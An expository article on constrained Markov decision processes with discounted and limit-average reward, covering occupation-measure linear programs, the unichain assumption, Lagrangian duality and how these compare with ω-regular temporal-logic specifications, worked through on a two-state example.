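# Constrained Markov decision processes with discounted or limit-average reward, and how they compare with ω-regular specifications

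## What are constrained reward problems and ω-regular specifications?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a controller observes the state of a system and picks an action. The system then moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. MDPs are the usual model for planning in telecommunications, robotics and inventory control, and for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error.

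The textbook problem has one quantity to maximise, but practical problems often have more. In Zadorojniy's thesis *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications* (2004), a transmitter has to send codewords over a noisy channel. Higher power shortens delays because fewer transmissions fail, but lower power saves the battery. The task is to minimise the average delay while keeping the average power under a limit. This is a constrained MDP, in which the objective and the constraints are both defined by rewards or costs that accrue step by step.

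Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, usually state requirements differently, by describing which infinite sequences of events are acceptable, such as those in which a robot returns to its charging station again and again. They then ask how probable the controller can make an acceptable sequence. If a finite automaton can recognise the acceptable sequences, the description is an ω-regular specification (ω, omega, stands for the length of an infinite sequence). One can often write the same everyday requirement in either form, but the two versions may require different behaviour, and sometimes a different kind of policy.

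### Processes, runs and policies

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a start state s₀, and, for every state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to each state s′. A run records one play of the MDP as an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions, starting with s₀.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, may use everything that has happened so far and may randomise. A stationary policy uses only the current state, drawing the action from the same distribution on every visit to that state. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in a given state. Ten states with two actions each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, but even one state with two actions allows a continuum of randomised ones.

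In the definition used in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025), a mixture of policies draws one policy at random before the first step and follows it for the whole run. A randomised stationary policy instead draws an action at random on every visit to a state. A mixture of two stationary policies is generally not stationary, because the controller needs one bit of memory to record which policy was drawn.

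### Discounted and limit-average reward

A reward function assigns a number r(s,a) to taking action a in state s. A run yields an infinite sequence of rewards, where rₜ is the reward at step t. There are two common ways to combine these rewards into one number.

Discounted reward gives step t the weight γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

discounted reward = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

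Here E is the expected value over all runs that the policy can produce. The factor 1 − γ, which many authors leave out, makes the weights add up to one, so a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Without it, the value at γ = 0.99 would be 100. Zadorojniy, who follows the standard treatment, lists two further advantages: under a stationary policy the normalised value converges to the long-run average as γ approaches 1, and the linear programs for the two criteria take the same form.

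Limit-average reward, also called mean payoff or average reward, is the long-run average reward per step, with all steps weighted equally. The rewards from any finite number of initial steps don't change this average, so early steps matter only through the state they leave the process in.

The literature defines limit-average reward in two ways. One takes the expected average reward over the first T steps and then lets T grow. The other lets T grow along each run first and then takes the expectation. The average along a single run may not converge. For example, if a single state has two actions, *on* with reward 1 and *off* with reward 0, the controller can play on for one step, off for two, on for four, off for eight, and so on, doubling the number of steps each time. The running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Authors therefore replace the limit with the limit inferior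 (lim inf), the lowest value the average keeps returning to, which is 1/3 here.

The order in which we take the limit and the expectation can change the answer. Suppose the controller tosses a fair coin at the start, then plays the doubling pattern on heads and the same pattern with on and off exchanged on tails. The expected reward at every step is exactly 1/2, so the limit of the expected average is 1/2. But the lim inf of the average is 1/3 along every run, so the expected lim inf is 1/3. For bounded rewards, the expected lim inf can be smaller than the limit of the expected average, as it is here, but Fatou's lemma implies that it can't be larger.

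Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, use the limit of the expected average, and Wagner and colleagues use its lim inf. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, use the expected lim inf. Results for these versions are still comparable in most cases. Under a stationary policy on a finite MDP, or any policy with finite memory, the average converges with probability one, and since the rewards are bounded, the limit and the expectation can be swapped. The versions can differ only under policies with unlimited memory, such as the one with the doubling blocks. Below, limit-average reward means the lim inf of the expected average.

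### The constrained problem

A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and K further rewards, each with a threshold. Write J₀(π) for the value of the main reward under policy π, and J₁(π), …, J_K(π) for the values of the others, all discounted or all limit-average. The problem is

maximise J₀(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≥ θₖ for k = 1, …, K.

A policy is feasible if it meets all K thresholds, and the problem is feasible if such a policy exists. When K = 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

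The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued 2021). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Altman states the problem as minimising one expected cost while keeping the others below given bounds. Costs and rewards are interchangeable here, since requiring a cost c to average at most V is the same as requiring the reward 1 − c to average at least 1 − V. This works because the discounted and limit-average criteria, once normalised, are both weighted averages.

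Without constraints, there is a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every start state, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes. Zadorojniy points out that with constraints, a policy that is optimal from one start state may not be feasible from another, and from some start states no policy may be feasible. The definition of a constrained problem therefore includes the start state.

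Definitions also differ in which policies they allow. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* maximises over all history-dependent randomised policies, Yu and colleagues consider only stationary ones, and Wagner and colleagues explicitly allow mixtures. The choice matters because stationary policies suffice for some constrained problems but not for others.

All the constraints so far bound an expected value, which can hide large variation between runs. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server on which a user has a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The expected speed of 416 kB/s is a sensible measure for the operator, but no user ever gets that speed. A user would rather know the probability of getting at least, say, 1,500 kB/s. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská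 and Křetínský, 2015) calls the operator's view expectation semantics and the user's view satisfaction semantics, and studies problems that optimise the expectation under a satisfaction constraint. Altman's theory uses expectation semantics. An ω-regular constraint is closer to satisfaction semantics, because it bounds the probability that a run has some property.

### Recurrent classes, unichain and multichain

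Under a stationary policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and its long-run behaviour depends on which states it keeps revisiting. A state is recurrent if the chain, starting there, returns with probability one, and transient otherwise. The recurrent states form one or more recurrent classes. Once the chain enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in the class.

An MDP is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy gives a chain with exactly one recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states. Otherwise it is multichain. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, credit the unichain definition to the textbooks of Martin Puterman and Altman. An example of each:

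- Unichain: a machine runs fast or slow, breaks down sooner or later at either speed, and always goes back into service after repair. Whatever the policy, the chain moves between "working" and "broken" for ever, and these two states are its only recurrent class.
- Multichain: a robot stands before two one-way doors, each leading to a room with no exit. Each room is a recurrent class, whichever door the policy picks.

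In the unichain case, the limit-average reward of a stationary policy does not depend on the start state, because the chain reaches its only recurrent class after finitely many steps and those steps do not affect the average. In the robot example, the average depends on the room, so a choice at the first step can permanently determine the limit-average reward.

Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization*, require every policy, including randomised ones, to have a single recurrent class. On a finite MDP, this is equivalent to requiring it only of deterministic policies. Suppose a randomised stationary policy had two recurrent classes, and choose one of the actions it uses in each state. The chain still could not leave either class, so the resulting deterministic policy would also have at least two recurrent classes.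 Satheesh and Aggarwal stress that the unichain condition is weaker than ergodicity, the usual assumption in learning theory, because it allows transient states and periodic cycles.

A still weaker condition is that the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that it has a set of states within which some policy can get from any state to any other, and all remaining states are transient under every policy. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that every unichain MDP is weakly communicating, but some weakly communicating MDPs are not unichain. For example, an MDP with two states, each with the actions "stay" and "switch", is weakly communicating because the controller can get from either state to the other. The policy that stays in both states has two recurrent classes, so the MDP is multichain.

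Some papers, such as *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026), use "multichain" for the general case, with one or more recurrent classes, rather than only for MDPs that are not unichain. The unichain condition is hard to check on a large model because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Tsitsiklis proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether the condition fails is NP-complete. In practice, people tend to assume the condition holds or derive it from what they know about the system.

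### A two-state example

A two-state MDP is enough to compare the two formalisms. In state s₀ the controller can take action b, which loops back to s₀, or action a, which leads to state s₁. State s₁ is labelled ★, and the process always returns from it to s₀. The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A stationary policy is described by a single number, the probability q of taking a in s₀.

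The example is unichain. There are just two deterministic stationary policies to check, since the controller has no real choice in s₁:

- Always b (q = 0): the chain stays in s₀. The only recurrent class is {s₀}, and s₁ is transient.
- Always a (q = 1): the chain alternates between s₀ and s₁. The only recurrent class is {s₀, s₁}.

The second policy is also periodic, which the unichain condition allows. The probability of being in s₁ at step t switches between 0 and 1 and never converges, but the fraction of time spent in s₁ converges to 1/2, and limit-average reward depends only on such fractions.

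### Temporal logic and ω-regular specifications

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for properties of infinite sequences. Its raw material is the labels that a run produces. In the two-state example each step yields either ★ or nothing. The symbol ◇ means "at some point from now on", □ means "at every point from now on", and ¬ means "not". Four formulas cover most of what follows:

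| Formula | Meaning | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| ◇★ | ★ occurs at least once | reachability |
| □¬★ | ★ never occurs | safety |
| □◇★ | ★ occurs infinitely often | recurrence |
| ◇□¬★ | from some point on, ★ never occurs again | stability |

Read from the outside in, the third formula means that at every point a ★ is still to come. A run that takes a once and then b forever satisfies ◇★ and ◇□¬★ and violates the other two. Recurrence puts no lower limit on frequency, so a run in which ★ appears only around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies □◇★, although the share of steps with ★ tends to zero. Recurrence and stability are also prefix-independent, meaning that changing a finite beginning of a run never changes whether the run satisfies them. Reachability and safety are not, because a single early ★ is enough to satisfy reachability and violate safety.

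LTL has two more operators, ○ for "at the next step" and U for "until", which allow longer requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) consider a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, on an MDP laid out much like the two-state example. If ★ marks the petrol station, the formula is (¬★) U (★ ∧ ○□¬★), which means that a first ★ occurs, with none before it and none from the next step on.

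The ω-regular specifications include everything that LTL can express and some properties that it cannot, such as "no ★ at any even-numbered step" with no restriction on the odd-numbered steps. They are the specifications that a finite automaton can recognize, and the relevant kind of automaton here is the deterministic Rabin automaton. It has finitely many states, reads the labels of the run one at a time, and moves between states according to a fixed table. Because the sequence of labels never ends, acceptance depends on which automaton states recur rather than on a final state. The automaton has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of sets of its states, and it accepts the sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in Gᵢ infinitely often and every state in Bᵢ only finitely often.

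Three automaton states, *none*, *one* and *many*, are enough for "exactly one ★". Each ★ moves the automaton from *none* to *one*, or from *one* to *many*, and other labels do not change its state. The list has one pair, with G = {*one*} and B empty. The automaton can visit *one* infinitely often only by staying there forever, which happens if the run contains exactly one ★.

### The product MDP

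Acceptance depends on the automaton's state, which the MDP's state does not record, so the standard approach is to combine the two in a product MDP. Each state of the product is a pair (s, u) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability P(s′|s,a) if reading the label of s takes the automaton from u to u′, and with probability 0 otherwise. Because the automaton is deterministic, every run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and acceptance probabilities are the same in both. Le and colleagues label transitions instead of states, which lets them express requirements about actions too, but the construction is otherwise the same.

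In the example, the product for "exactly one ★" starts in (s₀, none). Action a leads to (s₁, none), and the next step, on which the automaton reads ★, leads to (s₀, one). If the controller then takes b forever, the run stays in (s₀, one) and the automaton accepts. A second a would lead to "many", which the automaton can never leave. The best policy therefore takes a in (s₀, none) and b in (s₀, one). This policy is deterministic and stationary on the product, but it needs memory on the original MDP because it takes different actions on different visits to s₀. The automaton's state is exactly the memory it needs.

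The product also reduces a question about infinite sequences to one about reaching certain sets of states. An end component is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, where a policy can stay for ever and reach every state from every other. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability one. The automaton accepts the run if that component is accepting, meaning that it contains a state from some Gᵢ and none from the matching Bᵢ. The product above has only one accepting end component, the state (s₀, one) with action b. To maximise the probability of acceptance, a controller has to reach accepting end components with the highest possible probability and, once inside, keep visiting all their states.

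A constrained ω-regular problem replaces the rewards in a constrained MDP with acceptance probabilities. The goal is to maximise the probability that the run satisfies one specification, subject to a minimum probability that it satisfies another. Wagner and colleagues give the example of an autonomous agent that should keep servicing certain locations while returning to its charging station again and again with at least a given probability. The product then needs two automata, one for the objective and one for the constraint.

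Discounted and limit-average rewards depend only on the probability of each state and action at each step. Zadorojniy quotes a theorem of Altman's that any policy can be replaced by one that looks only at the current state and the step number, without changing these probabilities. The replacement therefore has the same reward. The probability of satisfying an ω-regular specification can depend on more than these per-step probabilities. In the earlier example with a single state and the actions "on" and "off", one controller could toss a fair coin once and repeat the chosen action forever, while another could toss the coin afresh at every step. Both choose "on" with probability 1/2 at each step, and both have a limit-average reward of 1/2. But "on infinitely often" has probability 1/2 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

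The two-state example can carry a requirement of either type:

- ★ in at most 10% of steps. This limits a long-run share of time. As a reward constraint, every step outside s₁ earns 1, and the limit-average reward must be at least 0.9.
- ★ recurs for ever in at most 10% of runs. This limits the probability of □◇★. As an ω-regular constraint, ◇□¬★ must have probability at least 0.9.

Both are caps, so they matter only if the objective favours ★. In the first case, the objective is to maximize the share of steps with ★, subject to the cap. In the second, it is to maximize the probability that ★ occurs infinitely often, again subject to the cap. A stationary policy can adjust only the number q to meet either objective.

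## How is a constrained problem with discounted reward solved?

The standard method is to rewrite the problem as a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variables are how much discounted time the policy spends on each pair of state and action, and every reward and constraint is linear in them. Standard software solves such programs in polynomial time. Searching directly over policies is awkward because there are infinitely many history-dependent policies, and even for stationary ones the discounted reward is not a linear function of the action probabilities.

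According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012), d'Epenoux introduced linear programming for unconstrained discounted MDPs in 1960, and the study of additional constraints began with a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook. Recent work still builds on the same linear program, for example the learning method in *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024).

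### The occupation measure and the flow equations

Let α(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s. A fixed start state is the special case where α puts all its weight on one state. The occupation measure of a policy π gives each pair of state and action its discounted share of time:

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

These numbers are non-negative and add up to one. If the process stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step, x(s,a) would be the probability that its last step was action a in state s. At γ = 0.9, such a process would last ten steps on average.

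The discounted reward is the average of the one-step rewards under this measure:

Jₖ(π) = Σ_{s,a} rₖ(s,a) · x(s,a)

Two policies with the same occupation measure therefore have the same discounted reward under every reward function. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) gives this as the reason occupation measures matter.

Not every set of non-negative numbers that add up to one is an occupation measure, because the process can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Step 0 contributes (1 − γ)α(j) to the time spent in state j. At any later step t + 1, the probability of being in j is the sum, over all pairs (i,a), of the probability of that pair at step t times P(j|i,a). This holds for every policy, however long its memory, since the next state depends only on the current state and action. Multiplying by (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹ and adding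 over all t gives the flow equations, one for each state j:

Σ_a x(j,a) = (1 − γ)α(j) + γ · Σ_{i,a} P(j|i,a) · x(i,a)

Adding these equations over all j shows that the x(s,a) sum to one, so the program needs no separate equation for that.

### From a solution back to a policy

Every policy thus yields a solution of the flow equations. The converse also holds: every non-negative solution x is the occupation measure of a stationary policy, namely

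π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_a′ x(s,a′)

In states where the denominator is zero, the policy may do anything, because it never gets there.

To prove this, write x(s) for the denominator and P_π(j|i) for the probability of moving from i to j under π. Since x(i,a) = x(i)·π(a|i), the flow equations become

x(j) = (1 − γ)α(j) + γ · Σ_i x(i) · P_π(j|i)

The true state shares of π satisfy the same equations, so it is enough to show that they have only one solution. Let d be the difference between two solutions. Then d(j) = γ · Σ_i d(i)·P_π(j|i). The transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1, so taking absolute values and summing over j gives Σ|d(j)| ≤ γ · Σ|d(j)|. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero.

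Now take any policy at all, compute its occupation measure, and read off the stationary policy. The two agree on the objective and on all K constraints, so stationary policies suffice. The constrained problem is equivalent to this linear program:

maximise Σ_{s,a} r₀(s,a)·x(s,a)

subject to Σ_{s,a} rₖ(s,a)·x(s,a) ≥ θₖ for k = 1, …, K, the flow equations, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

If the program has a feasible solution, it has an optimal one, because the feasible set is closed and bounded. Zadorojniy quotes the equivalence as a theorem from Altman's book.

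The proof needs only γ < 1. It assumes nothing about recurrent classes, so it works for both unichain and multichain MDPs. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* establishes the same result for countably many states and actions with a general multichain structure. For limit-average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, the uniqueness step fails, and the unichain assumption is needed to restore uniqueness.

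The proof requires all rewards to share one discount factor. If their discount factors differ, so do their occupation measures, and a single system of flow equations no longer describes them all. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that checking feasibility is then NP-hard in general.

### The two-state example

In the example, the controller starts in s₀, where it can loop with b or go to the ★ state s₁ with a. The aim is to maximise the discounted share of ★ while keeping the share of other steps at 0.9 or more. There are three variables: x(s₀,a), x(s₀,b) and the share of ★, x(s₁). At γ = 0.9 the flow equations are

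x(s₀,a) + x(s₀,b) = 0.1 + 0.9·(x(s₀,b) + x(s₁))

x(s₁) = 0.9·x(s₀,a)

The objective increases with x(s₁), and the constraint is x(s₁) ≤ 0.1, so the optimal solution has x(s₁) = 0.1, x(s₀,a) ≈ 0.111 and x(s₀,b) ≈ 0.789. In s₀, the policy takes a with probability q = 0.111/0.9 ≈ 0.123.

The formula for a general q follows in the same way. If m is the share of time in s₀, then the share in ★ is γqm, and the two add up to one. So m = 1/(1 + γq), and the share in ★ is γq/(1 + γq). This share rises from 0 at q = 0 to about 0.474 at q = 1.

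The example also shows that the change of variables discards information about how many times ★ occurs. The policy that takes a once and b ever after spends 0.1 of its discounted time on a, 0.09 on ★ and 0.81 on b. The stationary policy with the same occupation measure has q = 0.1/0.91 ≈ 0.11. No discounted reward can distinguish the two policies, although the first produces exactly one ★ and the second produces infinitely many with probability one.

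### How much randomisation an optimal policy needs

The example has one constraint, and its optimal policy randomises in one state. In general, K constraints require at most K actions in total beyond the one that each state needs. This bound comes from counting the positive variables at a vertex, or corner, of the feasible set.

*Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (Kallenberg, 1983) collects the two facts about linear programs that the argument uses. A program with a finite optimum has an optimal solution at a vertex. At a vertex, the coefficient columns of the positive variables are linearly independent, so there cannot be more positive variables than equations.

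Adding a slack variable to each of the K constraints, to measure how far the policy exceeds the threshold, turns them into equations. There are now |S| + K equations. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive x(s,a). These account for |S| of the positive variables, so there can be at most K more. If the policy never visits some state j, the flow equation for j contains no positive variable, because the process neither starts in j nor ever moves there. Both the state and its equation can then be left out of the count, and the bound of K extra actions still holds.

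Slack variables also count towards the bound. A constraint that the policy satisfies with room to spare has positive slack and takes one of the K places, so only constraints that hold with equality can make randomisation necessary. In the example, the cap holds with equality and all three variables are positive, which is the maximum for two states and one constraint. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) extends the bound to countably many states.

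A mixture of deterministic policies can also solve the problem. Denardo and colleagues recall that the possible occupation measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, whose vertices are the occupation measures of deterministic stationary policies. Every point in the polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so for a problem with K constraints, some mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal. Denardo and colleagues show how to order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state.

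However, the mixture weights are not the stationary policy's action probabilities. In the example, "always a" has a ★ share of 0.474, so a mixture that reaches a share of 0.1 must draw it with probability 0.1/0.474 ≈ 0.211, whereas the stationary policy takes a with probability 0.123. They differ because under the stationary policy the process leaves s₀ for a step after each a, but stays there after each b, where the policy chooses again.

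A randomised stationary policy may toss a coin infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz show that there are optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation along any run. In the example, the controller can take a at step 0, which uses 0.09 of the cap. When it returns to s₀ at step 2, it takes a again with probability 0.137, which uses an expected 0.137 · 0.0729 ≈ 0.01 more. After that it always takes b. This policy reaches the optimum of 0.1 with a single coin toss, but it has to keep track of time.

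In the example, ruling out randomisation lowers the best achievable share from 0.1 to 0, because "always a" breaks the cap and "always b" never reaches ★. There are still practical reasons to want a deterministic policy, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists accountability and explainability among them. But requiring one also makes the computation harder, because checking whether a feasible deterministic stationary policy exists is NP-hard.

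The proof encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route along the edges of a graph can visit each of its N vertices exactly once and return to the start. The vertices are the states, the edges are the actions, and each departure from the start vertex earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every m steps has normalised discounted reward (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound on this reward, can force m = N. The feasible deterministic policies are then exactly the Hamiltonian cycles. If randomised policies are allowed, the problem can be solved as a linear program, and the two bounds only add two linear constraints to it.

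### Why the start state matters

The start distribution α appears in the flow equations, and under constraints it can change the optimal policy. If the example starts in s₁ instead of s₀, the first step is a ★ with weight 1 − γ = 0.1. This uses up the whole cap of 10%, so the only feasible behaviour is to take b for ever. From s₀, the optimal stationary policy takes a with probability 0.123. With a cap of 9%, the problem would still be feasible from s₀ but not from s₁.

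In an unconstrained MDP, the best action in a state is the one with the highest expected future reward, however the controller got there. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for whatever state the process has reached. Dynamic programming relies on this principle to compute good actions from the values of later states. The example violates it. A controller that follows the optimal policy from s₀ will eventually reach s₁. If it then solved the problem again, with the full cap and s₁ as the start state, it would switch permanently to b. The original policy is still optimal for the original problem, because that problem's cap applies to the average over all runs from s₀, including those in which ★ comes late or hardly at all.

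*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a multichain MDP with constraints on expected state-action frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. This problem does not arise when the constraints apply to individual sample paths.

The best action in a state can depend on the probability of starting there, because the constraint averages over all runs, including those that never visit the state. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a controller in state L can stay, for no reward, or move to state R, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. Every step in R earns +1 on both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the constrained reward must average at least 0. If at most half of the runs start in L, the controller can always move, because the runs that start in R make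 up for the losses. If three quarters start in L, it must stay with probability 2/3, and if all of them do, it must always stay.

### Multipliers and the dual program

Another approach is to put a price on each constraint. Give constraint k a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J₀(π) + Σₖ λₖ · (Jₖ(π) − θₖ)

For fixed λ, maximising L is an unconstrained problem with the combined reward r₀ + Σₖ λₖrₖ, apart from a constant. D(λ) denotes the maximum of L. A feasible policy has Jₖ(π) ≥ θₖ for every k, so its Lagrangian is at least J₀(π). Hence D(λ) is an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound.

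It can also be written as a linear program, with one variable V(s) for each state and one multiplier for each constraint:

minimise (1 − γ) · Σ_s α(s)·V(s) − Σₖ λₖθₖ

subject to V(s) ≥ r₀(s,a) + Σₖ λₖrₖ(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) for all s and a, and λₖ ≥ 0.

For given multipliers, the smallest V that meets these inequalities is the optimal value function, without the factor 1 − γ, of the MDP with the combined reward. If the constrained problem is feasible, both programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem for finite linear programs, which does not require any policy to strictly exceed the thresholds. With countably many states, this equality requires further conditions. Altman (1998) works them out in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* for a class of problems that includes discounted ones.

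Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the absence of a duality gap is surprising from the perspective of policies, because the rewards are not concave functions of the action probabilities. There is no gap because the rewards and constraints are linear in the occupation measure.

Complementary slackness links the optimal solutions of the two programs. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, and x(s,a) can be positive only if the dual inequality for s and a holds with equality. The second condition means that the optimal policy uses only actions that are best for the combined reward, so if it randomises between two actions, both must be equally good for that reward.

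Zadorojniy uses these conditions to show how the solution changes with the limit. Suppose one constraint holds with equality and an optimal policy randomises between two actions in one state. Over a range of limits, adjusting only the probability in that state keeps the policy optimal, and the multipliers stay the same. In the example, q = c/(γ(1 − c)) and λ = 1 for any cap c up to 0.474. The multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal objective changes with the cap, so raising the cap by 0.01 raises the optimal share of ★ by 0.01.

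### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Finding the optimal multipliers, using them to combine the rewards, and running a standard method may not solve a constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the assumption that it will the scalarization fallacy. The optimal policy maximises the combined reward, but many other policies may too, including some that violate the constraints.

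In the example, ★ steps earn 1 on the objective, and all other steps earn 1 on the constraint. With multiplier λ, the combined reward is 1 for a ★ step and λ for any other step.

| Multiplier | Stationary policies that maximise the combined reward | Share of ★ |
|---|---|---|
| λ < 1 | only "always a" | 0.474, which breaks the cap |
| λ = 1 | all of them | anything from 0 to 0.474 |
| λ > 1 | only "always b" | 0, which wastes the cap |

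The dual optimum is at λ = 1, where D(λ) = 0.1, the best share of ★ under the cap. So the multiplier gives the right value but no information about the policy. The combined reward is the same everywhere, so a standard solver may well return "always a".

The tie is unavoidable whenever all optimal stationary policies randomise. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic policy maximises the combined reward. Since no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem here, that policy must either violate a constraint or do worse on the objective. The same argument applies to any reward on states and actions, not only those built from multipliers, so no such reward can make the policy with q ≈ 0.123 the only optimal one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) proves more generally that goals defined by convex functions of the occupation measure,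 a class that includes constrained MDPs, cannot always be expressed by a stationary reward function.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same effect in a monitoring task with limit-average reward. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 solves the task. But if both multipliers are below 1, an agent that maximises the combined reward visits the base as often as possible, which is half the time. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region for ever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

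When the model is known, the tie causes little trouble. One can solve the original linear program and read the policy off x, or use the multipliers to find the tied actions and then choose among them so that the constraints with positive multipliers hold with equality and the others still hold. The tie is a more serious problem for methods that never compute x and instead alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares two versions of such a method on a problem with one state and two actions. The policy converges to the optimum if the multiplier adapts faster than the policy. If the policy adapts faster, which the post describes as the usual choice in the learning literature, it keeps swinging between the two deterministic policies. The post does not give a full convergence proof for the first version.

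Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this account. They gave the policy a step size ten times that of the multipliers, and over 400,000 short trials it kept switching instead of settling. Their own algorithm lets the policy keep switching. It raises a multiplier when the agent falls behind on a constraint, lowers it when the agent is ahead, and always follows a policy that is best for the current multipliers. The multipliers therefore record the accumulated shortfall. None of these policies has to be feasible on its own. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages still meet the constraints with probability one and that the objective comes close to its optimum, under conditions that include the existence of a policy that exceeds every threshold.

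That guarantee depends on weighting all steps equally. With discounted reward, a correction at step 100 has almost no weight at γ = 0.9, so a controller cannot make up for early violations later in the same run. It can instead use an equal-weight mixture of the policies the algorithm has visited. The mixture's occupation measure is the average of those policies' occupation measures, and the constraints apply to that average.

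## What does the unichain assumption add for limit-average reward?

For limit-average reward, the unichain assumption serves the same purpose as γ < 1 for discounted reward. It ensures that each solution of the linear program matches the long-run behaviour of the stationary policy derived from it, whatever the start state.

The program itself changes little. The variables x(s,a) are now long-run shares of time instead of discounted ones. In the form that Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) use in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, with rewards in place of costs, it is:

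maximise Σ_{s,a} r₀(s,a)·x(s,a)

subject to Σ_{s,a} rₖ(s,a)·x(s,a) ≥ θₖ for k = 1, …, K,

Σ_a x(j,a) = Σ_{i,a} P(j|i,a)·x(i,a) for every state j,

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The equations in the third line are the balance equations, which require the process to enter each state as often as it leaves. Setting γ = 1 in the flow equations of the discounted program gives the same equations, and the start distribution α drops out. In the discounted program, adding the flow equations over all states forces the variables to sum to one. Adding the balance equations only shows that this sum equals itself, so the limit-average program needs a separate equation to set it to one.

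### Where the proof uses the assumption

The half of the proof showing that no policy can do better than the linear program works for any MDP. For a policy with any amount of memory, let x_T(s,a) be the expected share of the first T steps that it spends on action a in state s. The expected numbers of arrivals in a state and departures from it differ by at most one, so x_T violates each balance equation by at most 1/T. Because these shares are bounded, x_T converges along some sequence of growing T, and the limit x satisfies the balance equations exactly. Along that sequence, the average of each reward tends to Σ rₖ(s,a)·x(s,a), which is at least the lim inf of the policy's average reward. So x meets every threshold that the policy meets, and its objective is at least as high.

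The other half starts from a solution x and reads off a stationary policy π as before, with arbitrary actions in states where the total x(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) is zero. The balance equations then become

x(j) = Σ_i x(i)·P_π(j|i)

A distribution with this property is a stationary distribution of the chain, meaning that if the current state has this distribution, so does the next one. The discounted proof used γ < 1 to show that the solution is unique. At γ = 1 there may be many solutions, because every recurrent class has its own stationary distribution, and any weighted average of these is also stationary. Under the unichain assumption, there is only one recurrent class and therefore only one stationary distribution. The long-run shares of π also satisfy the equations, so they must equal x.

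The unichain assumption also makes the arbitrary actions harmless. A stationary distribution gives zero mass to transient states and, when there is only one recurrent class, positive mass to every state in that class. A state with zero mass must therefore be transient under π, whatever action we picked there. Every run ends up in the one recurrent class, so the limit-average reward does not depend on the start state. Without the assumption, an arbitrary action could trap the process in a state to which the solution gives zero mass.

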